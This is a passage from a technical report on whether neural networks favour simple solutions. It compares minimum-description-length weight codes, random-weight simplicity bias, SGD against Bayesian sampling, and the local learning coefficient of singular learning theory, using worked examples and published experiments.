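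Describing a network by its weights requires a rule for turning numbers into bits. Lan and colleagues write each weight as a fraction and put the length of each whole number before it to show where it ends. The number 2 becomes 11010 and 5 becomes 1110101, so the weight +2/5 takes 13 bits including its sign. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) uses the same code and compares the weights 0.1 and 0.02234. The weight 0.1 is 1/10 and takes 13 bits. The weight 0.02234 is smaller but takes 57 bits, because as a fraction it is 1117/50,000.

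For the three XOR networks in the opening section, leaving out zeros, this code gives 42 bits for the difference network, 51 for the counting network and 78 for the rescaled one. K(f) is the same for all three. The weight norm puts them in the same order as the weight code, but the two orders can differ. As an extreme example, Abudy (2025), in *Minimum Description Length for Regularization and Generalization in Neural Networks*, imagines a single weight, less than 1, that stores the whole of *War and Peace* in the digits after its decimal point.

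One can also count the bits needed to send the training labels to someone who already has the inputs. A label to which the model gives probability q takes −log₂ q bits, so the total is the training loss in bits. Without a model, the 50,000 CIFAR10 labels in the random-label experiments take about 166,000 bits, since each is one of ten classes. A network that predicts them perfectly reduces this to almost nothing, but the receiver then needs the network too. The minimum description length (MDL) principle therefore minimises |H| + |D:H|, where |H| is the length in bits of the network and |D:H| that of the data given the network.

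At 32 bits per weight, the small Inception network from those experiments takes about 53 million bits, over 300 times as many as the labels it helps to send. Storing each weight only as precisely as the predictions require would save most of this. The sender can also avoid sending weights at all. Sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks, and the sender transmits a first batch of labels. Both train on that batch in the same way, then use the resulting predictions to encode the next batch, and so on. The total length is the sum of the losses on each batch before training on it, so a network that learns quickly gives a short code however many weights it has.

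Random labels show how misleading a network's raw file size can be. Almost no random labelling of those images can be described in much less than 166,000 bits, so a network that reproduces one must contain about that much information. For Inception, this is only a tenth of a bit per weight.

A weight code combined with a program for running the network is a program for f, so K(f) is at most the length of the weight code plus a constant. A function with low K(f) can still require a long weight code, because a short program can repeat a step a million times, which a network with a few layers cannot do.

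### Drawing weights at random

The best-developed argument that neural networks favour short descriptions concerns networks before training. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis study the map from a network's weights to the function it computes. How often a function f appears across many random draws of the weights estimates P(f), the share of parameter space that f occupies.

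These shares can be extremely unequal even in a tiny network. Suppose a single unit has seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if their weighted sum is positive. There are 128 possible input combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, ways to assign outputs to them. The function that always outputs 0 appears whenever all seven weights are negative, which happens once in 128 draws. In the supplement to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) cite a more general proof that every achievable number of ones among the outputs is equally likely for such a unit. Far fewer functions output 1 for just one input combination than for 64, so functions with few ones get much larger shares on average.

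A coding argument connects P(f) to K(f). Give each function a code word of about −log₂ P(f) bits, so that common functions have short words. If the possible weight settings are finite in number, a program can go through all of them, rebuild the table of code words and look up the function for any given word. The program and the word together specify f in −log₂ P(f) + c bits, where c covers the instructions, including a description of the architecture. K(f) cannot exceed this, so

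P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c).

A function that occupies a lot of parameter space must therefore have a short description. Experiments need a computable estimate K̃(f) in place of K(f), and use the form

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the network and the estimate but not on f. For functions with only 128 output bits, c could easily be larger than 128, and the original theorem would then exclude nothing. Valle-Pérez and co-authors also acknowledge that the theory does not prove that any map is biased, only what form a bias would take. The evidence for the bound in small networks is therefore mainly experimental.

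Mingard's Oxford thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), describes the main experiment, which drew random weights 10⁸ times for fully connected networks with seven binary inputs and ten layers, the hidden ones 40 units wide. Each resulting function becomes a string of 128 outputs, listed in the order of the inputs. The complexity estimate K̃ comes from Lempel-Ziv compression, which roughly counts how many new patterns appear as the string is read from left to right. Simple functions appeared repeatedly, and the maximum frequency at a given K̃ fell roughly exponentially as K̃ rose. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of even one repeat in 10⁸ draws would be about 10⁻²³.

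How fast a function's probability falls with its complexity matters because complex functions are so numerous. About 2^K functions have complexity K. If each has probability 2^(−aK), together they have probability 2^((1−a)K). When a = 1, all levels of complexity are about equally likely, and a function's probability is inversely proportional to its probability rank. Mingard finds this relation, Zipf's law, in a wide range of models and datasets. When a is below 1, each complex function is still less likely than each simple one, but a random draw will almost always give a complex one.

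### Comparing gradient descent with random draws

Training data can be included by guess and check, as in the tests of the volume hypothesis. The Bayesian posterior probability of a function f, P_B(f|S), is its share of the random draws that fit the training set S. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), by Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis, compares this with P_SGD(f|S), the probability that SGD starting from random weights ends at f.

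They trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks many times to zero training error, on images of digits and clothing and on film reviews. They counted two trained networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to a fixed set of test examples. Guess and check would take far too long on such data, so they estimated P_B with Gaussian processes, which describe infinitely wide networks. P_B correlated strongly with the probability that SGD found a function, and SGD mostly found the few functions with high P_B. They conclude that SGD "behaves to first order like a Bayesian optimiser", and that it is not the main source of the networks' inductive bias.

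Probabilities that correlate across many orders of magnitude can still differ greatly for individual functions. Mingard and colleagues distinguish why networks with so many parameters generalise at all from how to make a working network a few points better. They think optimiser settings mostly affect the second, and cite a result in which small batches raised test accuracy by up to 5%. As further evidence, they point to Gaussian processes and related methods, which don't use SGD but generalise nearly as well as networks.

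However, these methods describe infinitely wide networks, in which the correlations between hidden activities stay fixed during training. Mingard's thesis also examines narrower networks, which can stop matching Bayesian sampling as they learn new features. A network's hidden activity would have to change for it to acquire internal search during training, so the infinite-width approximation leaves out the kind of learning that matters most to whether this happens.

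The 2025 Occam's razor paper changed the strength of the bias directly. It used tanh networks and drew their initial weights with variance σ_w² divided by the layer width. When σ_w is above 1, these networks are in the chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Raising σ_w from 1 to 8 made complex functions more common. In the limit of infinite depth, all functions become equally likely.

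The networks were then trained to zero error on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested on the rest. The networks with σ_w = 8 made many more errors than those with σ_w = 1 on simple target functions, and both did badly on very complex ones. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any given 64 labels, and a learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance.

This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because the architecture, the data and the training error were the same. But σ_w also changes where training starts. In the earlier regression example, moving the starting point changed which perfect fit gradient descent reached, although the set of perfect fits stayed the same. So the experiment shows that the distribution of initial weights matters, but it can't fully separate the effect of volume from that of the path.

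### Simple functions that are rare

The bound only sets an upper limit on how common a function can be. It would also hold for a network that could compute only constant functions, so it cannot show that simple functions are common or easy to learn.

Copying a string of bits from input to output is a counterexample. The program is short, but a fully connected network has to learn the connection for each bit separately. If the network trains only on odd numbers written in binary, the last bit is always 1, so copying that bit and always outputting 1 fit the training data equally well. A learner biased towards short programs would copy every bit by the same rule. The network instead tends to fail on even numbers, because nothing in its architecture relates the last bit to the others.

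Mingard and colleagues reply that the functions in their samples are also consistent with a statistical lower bound, so random draws typically produce functions with probabilities near the upper bound. This result describes typical draws and allows exceptions such as copying. A different architecture can remove a particular exception, for instance by sharing weights across positions, but then the relevant notion of simplicity depends partly on the architecture.

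Lempel-Ziv compression also detects little besides repeated patterns. A short program can generate the binary digits of π, but Lempel-Ziv compression hardly shortens them. The complexity estimate also depends on the order of the inputs, and converting continuous inputs into bits discards information about how close together they are. Mingard and colleagues reply that on Boolean functions (those with binary inputs and outputs) the estimate correlates well with other measures, including the number of operations in a logical expression for the function, the density of its decision boundaries and its sensitivity to changes in the input. They add that, to their knowledge, nobody has yet made such comparisons for image datasets like MNIST and CIFAR10.

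This agreement makes the results more robust but harder to interpret. If the functions that random networks produce are both compressible and insensitive to their inputs, the experiments cannot show which property the networks are biased toward. Smooth functions have short descriptions, but so do many functions that are not smooth. The results are therefore also compatible with a bias toward something like low geometric complexity, which has no particular connection to programs.

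The bias also varies with the architecture and the activation function. Mingard and colleagues cite a proof that in infinitely wide ReLU networks, the bias towards outputs that are mostly 0 or mostly 1 grows stronger with each added layer. Yang and co-authors found that the bias starts to disappear in networks with tanh or similar units once the initial weights are large enough to make the network chaotic. People rarely train networks with such settings, but the finding shows that having many parameters is not enough to produce a preference for simple functions.

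### A network in which small weights mean a short formula

Mingard constructs a network in which small weights and short descriptions are exactly related.

The descriptions are logical formulas in disjunctive normal form, which join clauses with OR. Each clause joins inputs, or negated inputs, with AND. XOR, for example, is (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a), which has length 4, counting each appearance of an input. One can write any function this way by including a clause for each combination of input values on which it is 1, which amounts to a lookup table. Shorter formulas merge several entries of the table into one clause. Mingard also allows a NOT in front of the whole formula.

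Each hidden ReLU unit in the network corresponds to a clause. Its first-layer weights are 1 for each plain input in the clause, −1 for each negated input and 0 for the rest. Its bias is 1 minus the number of plain inputs in the clause, so it outputs 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise. The network outputs 1 if any selected hidden unit does. For XOR, the hidden units are max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a), as in the difference network.

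Each nonzero weight adds 1 to the squared norm of the first layer and one term to the formula. The smallest squared first-layer norm among networks that compute f is therefore the length of the shortest formula for f. This works because the weights have only three possible values, so, unlike in ordinary networks, rescaling can't shrink them and they can't store information in their decimals.

Mingard drew 10⁸ random parameter settings for this network with four inputs, and found all but 631 of the 65,536 possible functions. The constant functions were the most common, and functions with short formulas generally occupied much more of parameter space than those with long ones. Some functions were far rarer than others with formulas of similar length, which the bound allows because it is one-sided. Parity functions, which depend on whether the number of ones in the input is odd, were a notable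 example.

To study training, Mingard used functions of seven inputs and gave the network between 16 and 96 of the 128 cases. Gradient descent cannot train weights with three discrete values, so he used Metropolis sampling. This method proposes a random change to the weights and accepts it with probability

min(1, e^(−κΔL − λΔ‖θ‖²)),

where ΔL is the change in the loss and λ is the strength of weight decay. With κ set to 1,000, the sampler spends nearly all its time at perfect fits. Among these, weight decay multiplies the probability of each function by roughly e^(−λK), where K is now the length of its shortest formula.

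One test function had a shortest formula of eight clauses with four terms each. Without weight decay, the first-layer weights became sparse but did not match this formula. With weight decay of λ = 0.01, the network learned the formula exactly and classified all the remaining cases correctly. Weight decay did not help with the functions that had the longest formulas. Since finding the shortest formula is NP-hard, one should not expect any efficient training method to succeed in every case.

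Mingard also tried a greedy search that checks every change to a single weight and makes one of those that reduce the error most. Its learning curves resembled the sampler's, but he acknowledges that neither method captures all the properties of SGD or Adam. This kind of description is also very restrictive, because some functions with tiny programs need enormous formulas in this form. A preference for short formulas is therefore closer to a preference for compact lookup tables than for short programs.

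### Training that starts from a perfect solution

Lan and colleagues tested whether ordinary training finds a solution whose weights can be encoded briefly when such a solution is known to exist. The task was to predict the next symbol in strings of a's followed by equally many b's. A counter solves this exactly by adding one for each a, subtracting one for each b, and predicting the end of the string when the count reaches zero.

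They built such a counter by hand in an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory, using three memory units. It was correct at every length they tested, up to 1,500 a's. They then trained networks of the same size in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the random seed, the weight penalty and other settings. The network with the lowest validation loss was correct up to 72 a's, although its training strings had at most 21. It had learned to count, but imprecisely, and from 73 a's onwards it accepted strings with one b too few.

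| | Hand-built network | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Test accuracy, up to 1,500 a's | 100% | 77.3% |
| Squared weight norm | about 372,000 | about 420 |
| Description length of weights and data together | about 3,920 | about 5,880 |

The last two rows give the lowest values that Lan and colleagues found in the neighbourhood of each network. The two networks have almost identical training loss, but the hand-built counter has a larger weight norm and a shorter description length. It needs large weights because its internal gates have to be almost fully open or shut to keep the count exact, but many of these weights are 127 or −127, which take few bits to write down. The trained network's weights are much smaller, but they have long strings of digits and so take more bits.

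The best training run therefore missed a solution that was shorter and generalised perfectly, and ended at one with much smaller weights. This result fits a preference for small weights, or for solutions close to small initial weights, better than a preference for short descriptions. However, it comes from one language and one very small architecture.

Lan and colleagues also changed the hand-built network's weights along two random directions and evaluated each objective on the resulting grid. When the objective included a penalty on weight size, the lowest point was a different, less accurate network. When it included description length, the lowest point was the hand-built network. This test is less informative than it looks because a random step turns nearly every simple fraction into a complicated one. Almost any network with round weights would therefore be the lowest point on its own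 grid, whether or not it solved the task.

Abudy and colleagues ran a better test by starting training from perfect networks for six small formal languages, including matched brackets, nested sums and a fragment of English. They used a genetic algorithm because gradient descent cannot minimise the length of the weight code, which jumps up and down as a weight changes. The algorithm makes random changes to copies of networks and discards those that score worse. Weights remain fractions throughout, so the search can move from one simple fraction to another.

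When the algorithm could change only weights and biases, the description-length objective kept the test loss within 0.8% of the theoretical optimum in all six languages. The loss was up to 39.3% above the optimum with a penalty on squared weights, and up to 38.4% above it without a penalty. But for the simplest languages, all the objectives kept the loss within about 1% of the optimum.

When the algorithm could also change the architecture, minimising description length sometimes replaced a perfect network with an imperfect one. For strings with two kinds of brackets, it replaced a 579-bit network with a 327-bit one whose test loss was 2% above the optimum. For the fragment of English, it more than halved the length of the network's description, but the new network gave some correct symbols a probability of zero. With limited training data, an imperfect network can have the shorter total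 description.

Abudy gives the full results for gradient descent, which cover only the three languages with suitable differentiable networks. Training used Adam for 1,000 passes through the data. The table shows what happened without any penalty on the weights:

| Language | Weight code, bits | Sum of absolute weights | Test loss above optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal runs of a and b | 274 → 5,524 | 56.9 → 57.9 | 0.1% → 0.2% |
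| Equal runs of a, b and c | 599 → 20,043 | 91.3 → 92.5 | 0.0% → 0.1% |
| One kind of bracket | 148 → 4,876 | 20.8 → 21.1 | 0.8% → 1.0% |

The weights barely changed in size and the networks remained almost as accurate, but the weight code became 20 to 33 times longer. A small update that turns a weight of 2 into 2.013 lengthens its code from 9 bits to 45. With a penalty on absolute or squared weights, the code grew by similar amounts and the test loss ended between 0.3% and 5.0% above the optimum.

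Abudy and colleagues attribute the failures to the objective and argue that the optimiser cannot correct for it. Their runs with a genetic algorithm show that the objective matters when the optimiser stays the same. But they never combined description length with gradient descent, so the experiments don't show how a differentiable version of that penalty would perform.

These runs show that gradient descent does not preserve weights with short exact descriptions. This is unsurprising, because its updates depend on the slope of the loss, which has no special value where a weight is a simple fraction. The runs do not show that gradient descent favours long descriptions among solutions of equal loss. A finite sample almost never has exactly the same frequencies as the language it comes from, so the perfect network is not quite at the minimum of the training loss. Gradient descent moves away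 from it to fit the sample slightly better, and would do so even if it favoured short descriptions among equally good fits.

Most of the added bits probably describe digits that hardly affect the predictions. If 2 works as well as 2.013, a code that stores each weight only to the necessary precision can use 2. Lan and colleagues trace related ideas to the 1990s, when Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used description length to justify searching for flat minima, regions where changing the weights barely changes the error. Gradient descent might favour short descriptions in this sense even though it doesn't favour simple fractions. The number of digits a solution needs depends on how much room there is around it before the loss rises, which the local learning coefficient measures.

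## The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures how quickly the volume of low-loss parameters around a solution shrinks as the tolerated loss gets smaller. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed to extend Bayesian statistics to singular models, including neural networks. Watanabe's learning coefficient describes a whole model, and *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) adapts it to a single local minimum. The local version is more practical because one rarely has access to a global minimum (*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, 2026).

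### The volume law

Let w* be a set of weights at a local minimum of L, where L is now the average loss over the distribution that the data come from, not just over the training set. Take all the weights near w* whose loss is within ε of L(w*), and call their volume V(ε). If the loss is analytic (equal to a power series around each point), then as ε goes to zero

V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), c is a positive constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. The number of bits needed to locate the low-loss region is −log₂ of the share of the neighbourhood it fills. To leading order this is λ log₂(1/ε), so halving the tolerance ε adds about λ bits. At small tolerances, a lower λ means the low-loss region fills a larger share of the neighbourhood.

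*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three two-parameter losses. The formulas below have the same three coefficients as those losses. The last column gives the exact cost when the neighbourhood is the square in which both weights lie between −1 and 1.

| Loss | λ | Leading cost at ε = 2⁻⁸ | Exact cost in the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 8 bits | 8.3 bits |
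| w₁² | 1/2 | 4 bits | 4.0 bits |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1.2 bits |

For the first loss, the low-loss region is a disc of radius √ε, whose area is proportional to ε. The second loss does not depend on w₂, so the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. The third loss is zero along both axes, but it rises only as the fourth power of w₂ when w₁ is fixed. The region around the line w₂ = 0 is therefore roughly ε^(1/4) wide, much wider than √ε when ε is small.

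The multiplicity m matters when equally wide valleys cross. The loss w₁²w₂² has λ = 1/2, like the strip, but m = 2. Its low-loss region fills a share √ε(1 + ½ log 1/ε) of the square, so at ε = 2⁻⁸ specifying the region takes 2.1 bits, compared with 4 for the strip. The LLC leaves out this difference because at small enough tolerances the power of ε matters far more than the logarithm.

### Why λ is half the parameter count in regular models

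In a regular model, different parameters give different predictions, and the loss curves upwards in every direction around its minimum. The region where the loss is within ε of its minimum is then an ellipsoid with width proportional to √ε in each of the d directions. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. Steeper curvature makes the ellipsoid smaller but changes only the constant c. Every minimum of a regular model therefore has the same λ, so λ can't be used to compare them.

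In a singular model, λ can be less than half the number of parameters. Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically contributes 1/2 to λ, and a flat direction contributes nothing. A direction that affects the loss only through a separate fourth-power term contributes 1/4.

Many losses don't split into separate directions like this. Watanabe used a theorem of Hironaka's to change coordinates until the loss near a minimum becomes a product of even powers, such as u₁^(2k₁)u₂^(2k₂), times a factor that is never zero. The change of coordinates also distorts volumes, by a factor such as u₁^(h₁)u₂^(h₂). Then λ is the smallest ratio (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ) across all the coordinate patches needed. For w₁² + w₂², one can set w₁ = u and w₂ = uv. The loss becomes u²(1 + v²) and areas pick up a factor |u|, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as before. This construction is also why λ is always rational.

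Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of variables leaves λ unchanged. Such a change multiplies small volumes by factors between two positive constants, so it affects only c. The difference network in the XOR example and its rescaled version therefore have the same LLC, although their weight norms differ. Rescaling a unit can change measures based on the curvature of the loss, because it makes the loss steeper in some weights and shallower in others.

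### An example with 18 parameters

A two-layer linear network computes BAx, where A and B are 3 × 3 matrices with 18 entries in total. Suppose the correct answer is Tx for some fixed matrix T, and the inputs vary in all three dimensions. The excess loss is then roughly proportional to the squared distance between BA and T. A regular model with 18 parameters would have λ = 9.

We can find the true value of λ by counting the directions in which the product BA can move. To first order, changing A by dA and B by dB changes the product by dB·A + B·dA. If A has rank a and B has rank b, these changes span 9 − (3 − a)(3 − b) dimensions of the space of 3 × 3 matrices. At most of the perfect fits, the loss curves upwards in exactly that many directions, and λ is half that number.

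If T is invertible, both factors must have rank 3, so the number is 9 and λ = 4.5. If T is zero, factors of ranks 1 and 2 can have a product of zero. The changes then miss two dimensions, and λ = 7/2 = 3.5. If T has rank 1, the factors can both have rank 2, which misses one dimension and gives λ = 4. If T has rank 2, λ is 4.5 again.

These are the lowest values of λ among the perfect fits for each rank. They match the formula that *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) credits to Aoyagi and Watanabe for this kind of model. With 3 × 3 factors and a target of rank r, the formula reduces to (3 + r)(9 − r)/8, plus 1/8 if r is even.

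As explained earlier, the smallest squared weight norm of two factors is twice the nuclear norm of their product. The two measures can then rank the same targets in opposite orders:

| Target T | Rank | Smallest squared weight norm | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero matrix | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| diag(10, 0, 0) | 1 | 20 | 4 |
| diag(1, 1, 0) | 2 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Identity | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |

The matrix diag(10, 0, 0) has a higher weight norm than the identity but a lower LLC. Replacing 10 with 0.1 would reduce the squared norm from 20 to 0.2 but leave λ at 4, because λ depends on the rank and not on the size of the entries. The LLC values in the table also hold at the factors with the smallest norm, which for diag(10, 0, 0) are both diag(√10, 0, 0).

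Two networks that compute the same function can have different LLCs. With A equal to the identity and B equal to zero, the network computes the zero function, but λ is 4.5 instead of 3.5. The LLC might therefore help distinguish between algorithms that produce the same outputs.

Lau and colleagues also plot Aoyagi's exact values for deeper linear networks. These values fall as the networks get deeper, even though the parameter count rises.

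### The free energy formula

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior distribution over weights and multiplies the probability of each setting w by e^(−nL_n(w)), where L_n(w) is the average loss on n training examples. Rescaling the results so that they add up to 1 gives the posterior. The posterior probability near w* depends on the loss at w* and on how many nearby settings are almost as good.

Settings whose excess loss is much more than 1/n contribute very little, because the exponential makes their weight tiny. The total weight around w* is therefore about e^(−nL_n(w*)) times V(1/n), and the volume law puts V(1/n) at about c n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). Taking the negative logarithm gives Watanabe's formula for the free energy,

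F = nL_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded as n grows.

Lower free energy means more posterior weight. In a regular model, the second term is (d/2) log n, the classical model selection penalty for having d parameters.

The leading terms, nL + λ log n, describe a trade-off between fit and complexity. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 higher than another's but a λ 10 lower. The posterior favours the simpler solution as long as 0.01n is less than 10 log n, which is true up to about 9,100 examples. With more data, it favours the more accurate one. Urdshals and colleagues call these reversals phase transitions. They note that the Bayesian theory explains them, but that similar changes during gradient descent remain empirical observations.

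When two solutions have the same loss, their relative posterior weight depends, to leading order, only on λ. With 10,000 examples, a solution whose λ is lower by 1 gets about 10,000 times as much posterior weight, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. *Patterning* (2026) calls this preference "internal model selection". A Bayesian learner therefore penalises the LLC, in the sense used throughout this report.

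The coefficient also controls how well a Bayesian learner predicts. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the learner's expected excess error on new data as λ/n, where n is the number of training examples. For the matrix network with a rank-1 target and 10,000 examples, this error is 0.0004, compared with 0.0009 for a regular model with the same number of parameters.

### A shorter code for singular models

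The previous section described codes that send a network first and then use its predictions to encode the data. Urdshals and colleagues prove that, for a model that can represent the true distribution, some two-part code has redundancy

R = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded remainder.

The redundancy is the extra length compared with a code built from the true distribution. Dividing it by log 2 converts it to bits.

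Sender and receiver agree on a finite grid of distributions such that every distribution in the model is close to a grid point. Each grid point gets a code word whose length is minus the logarithm of the fraction of parameter space that gives a distribution close to it. The sender transmits the code word for the grid point nearest to the best fit, then uses that grid point to encode the data. A finer grid shortens the encoded data but lengthens the code word. The best spacing corresponds to an error of about 1/n per example, since smaller differences are undetectable with n examples. At that spacing, the code word's length is about λ log n by the volume law.

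With 10,000 examples, the leading term for the matrix network is 53 bits for a target of rank 1 and 60 bits for an invertible one. For a regular model with 18 parameters, it would be about 120 bits. The proof assumes independent examples and a finite set of possible outcomes, among other conditions. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that independence is a poor assumption for language.

This theorem connects the LLC to description length, but only for a code built from the network's architecture. A distribution with a short code word does not necessarily have a short program, and a different architecture could give it a much longer code word.

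### Estimating the coefficient

Calculating λ exactly is possible only for a few kinds of model, so for most networks Lau and colleagues estimate it by sampling. By the volume law, leaving out the logarithm, the amount of parameter space with an excess loss near K is proportional to K^(λ−1). If one samples weights with probability proportional to e^(−nβK), the average excess loss is λ/(nβ). Here β is a setting that controls how far from the minimum the samples spread. Multiplying the average by nβ recovers λ:

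λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*).

The procedure has four steps.

1. Start from the trained weights w* and measure their loss.
2. Repeat the update w ← w − (s/2)[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise. The gradient comes from a small batch of examples, and the noise has variance s in each weight. The term with γ, the localisation strength, pulls the weights back towards w*, so that the samples describe this minimum and not some other one.
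3. Continue until the loss stops rising, and discard the samples up to that point.
4. Average the loss of the remaining samples, subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ.

The update in the second step is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is SGD with added noise. Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n, a value at which Watanabe's theory connects the average loss to the free energy.

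Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, for which Aoyagi's formula gives the true answer, and found it accurate using 10,000 to 50,000 sampling steps. However, the formula gives the lowest coefficient among all the perfect fits, while the estimator measures the coefficient at one of them. The matrix example shows that these can differ, although Lau and colleagues did not expect a large difference in their tests.

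If the step size s is too small, the samples do not spread far enough and the estimate of the local learning coefficient is too low. If s is too large, the estimate is too high or the weights diverge. Stopping the sampling too early also makes the estimate too low. If the sampling reaches weights with a lower loss than w*, the estimate can be negative.

The effect of γ is easy to calculate for a quadratic loss. A direction in which the loss has second derivative h should contribute 1/2 to λ, but it contributes only

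½ × nβh/(nβh + γ).

A direction therefore counts in full only if nβh is much larger than γ. Lau and colleagues used γ = 1 and nβ ≈ 4,600 for an image network trained on CIFAR10, so a direction gets half its full contribution at h ≈ 0.0002. For language models, Urdshals and colleagues used γ = 300 and nβ = 30, which raises this halfway point to h = 10. Many directions that would count almost in full under the image settings contribute very little under the language settings, so the two sets of estimates are not on the same scale.

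The estimates for these language models are in the hundreds, although the models have millions to billions of parameters. Urdshals and colleagues list this among the "serious problems" with current practice. They used a version of SGLD that adapts the step size for each weight, and ran chains of only 100 or 200 steps. They also report that the theoretically justified β was too small for stable estimation, and that changing β changes the estimates. They therefore compare only estimates made with the same settings on the same model at different points in training.

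*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that SGLD is not guaranteed to converge here, and that tuning it takes a lot of work when the true answer is unknown. It offers an exact calculation instead, but only for models with two parameters.

### Compressing the Pythia models

One practical way to compress a network is to round its weights to a coarse grid. If the low-loss region around the weights is large, the grid can be coarse, so a network with a low LLC should be easier to compress. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of language models with checkpoints saved throughout training.

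They rounded every weight in a model to one of a fixed number of evenly spaced values. For each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest number of grid intervals that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. This tolerance is generous, since a rise of 0.5 lowers the typical probability given to the correct next token by about 39%. Checkpoints with higher estimated LLCs needed finer grids. Straight lines fitted the relationship with R² of about 0.98 or higher, but only over selected ranges of checkpoints.

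Urdshals and colleagues derive that the number of bits per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of grid values, should grow in proportion to λ, but their straight-line fits are to the number of grid intervals itself. Both relationships can look straight over a short range. The formula also gives unrealistic absolute numbers. With λ = 500 and 6.9 billion parameters, it predicts about 0.00000007 bits per weight at this tolerance, while a grid with even two values needs one bit. The derivation assumes a very small tolerance and leaves out constants, so the experiment supports at most the claim that bits per weight increase with λ.

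Training time is a further complication. The estimated LLC rose during training, smoothly in all but the smallest models, and so did the fineness of the grid that the models needed. Anything else that rose steadily would also correlate with compressibility, and plotting the grid size against the training step gave curves of a similar shape. Other ways of compressing or disturbing the models gave less regular results:

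| Method | Relationship with the estimated LLC |
|---|---|
| Rounding over the full range of the weights | Same direction, but less close to a straight line |
| Replacing weight matrices with low-rank ones | Mostly as expected, but flat late in training for the 6.9-billion-parameter model |
| Adding noise in proportion to each weight | Mostly as expected |
| Adding the same amount of noise to every weight | No simple pattern |
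| Removing attention heads | Curves too irregular to compare |

Under the free energy formula, λ can rise during training if the loss falls enough to compensate. So, as with the weight norm, a rise does not show that training favours complexity. The Pythia results can't show that training penalises the LLC either, because they do not compare solutions of equal loss.

### Gradient descent is not a Bayesian sampler

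The preference for low λ has been proved for the Bayesian posterior. Gradient descent instead follows a single path from its starting point and can stop at a minimum with a higher λ than others with the same loss.

For example, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ from the first table is zero on both axes. Away from the origin, λ is 1/4 on the line w₂ = 0 and 1/2 on the line w₁ = 0, so with enough data the posterior lies almost entirely near w₂ = 0. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps 2w₁² − w₂² constant. From (1, 1) it ends at about (0.71, 0), where λ is 1/4, but from (½, 1) it ends at about (0, 0.71), where λ is 1/2. If the model fits every example perfectly, every example's gradient is zero, so the random batches of SGD add no noise to move the weights.

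Gradient descent can also strongly favour some solutions over others with the same LLC. In the earlier regression example, every perfect fit has λ = 1/2, because the loss curves in one direction and is flat in the other, but gradient descent from zero always finds (1, 2). In Razin and Cohen's matrix completion problem with two factors, every perfect fit has λ = 3/2, whatever the value of the missing entry, but training drives that entry towards infinity from half of the usual starting points. The LLC cannot explain either result, because both come from the path that gradient descent takes.

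The evidence is more favourable for realistic networks. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR10 with different settings, using five random seeds for each. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum (which carries part of each update over into the next) all gave lower estimated LLCs and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. Stronger weight decay also lowered the LLC. Dherin and colleagues found much the same pattern for geometric complexity. Both results show that low complexity accompanies the settings that generalise well, but not that SGD selects for it.

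*Almost Bayesian* (2025) compares the two distributions more directly. It groups trained networks into clusters of similar solutions and measures how often SGD and an approximate posterior land in each. SGD's solutions were concentrated at low LLC values. SGD favoured one cluster more strongly than the posterior did, but the two distributions agreed almost entirely after tempering, which flattens or sharpens a distribution by raising its probabilities to a power. The choice of power was guided by how well the theory matched the SGD results, so some of the agreement may come from fitting. The comparison also depends on how well SGLD approximates the posterior.

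*Math for AI safety* gives a theoretical reason to expect some resemblance: Khan and Rue derived SGD and many other optimisers as approximations to a single Bayesian rule. But approximating each update can still leave a large error in where a long run ends up, as the two-parameter example shows.

### Does a low coefficient mean a simple function?

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse sets aside the difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent because he considers the two similar enough. He had worked with Mingard on the comparison between SGD and random draws. He objects that even a perfect Bayesian learner that favours low λ might prefer complicated functions. Which functions have a low λ depends on how the model maps weights to functions, and the general theorems assume almost nothing about that mapping.

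Lau and colleagues accept the point and give their own example. Let f₁ be a simple function, such as the identity, and let f₂ be a large table of random answers. A model with one weight w between 0 and 1 computes

w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x).

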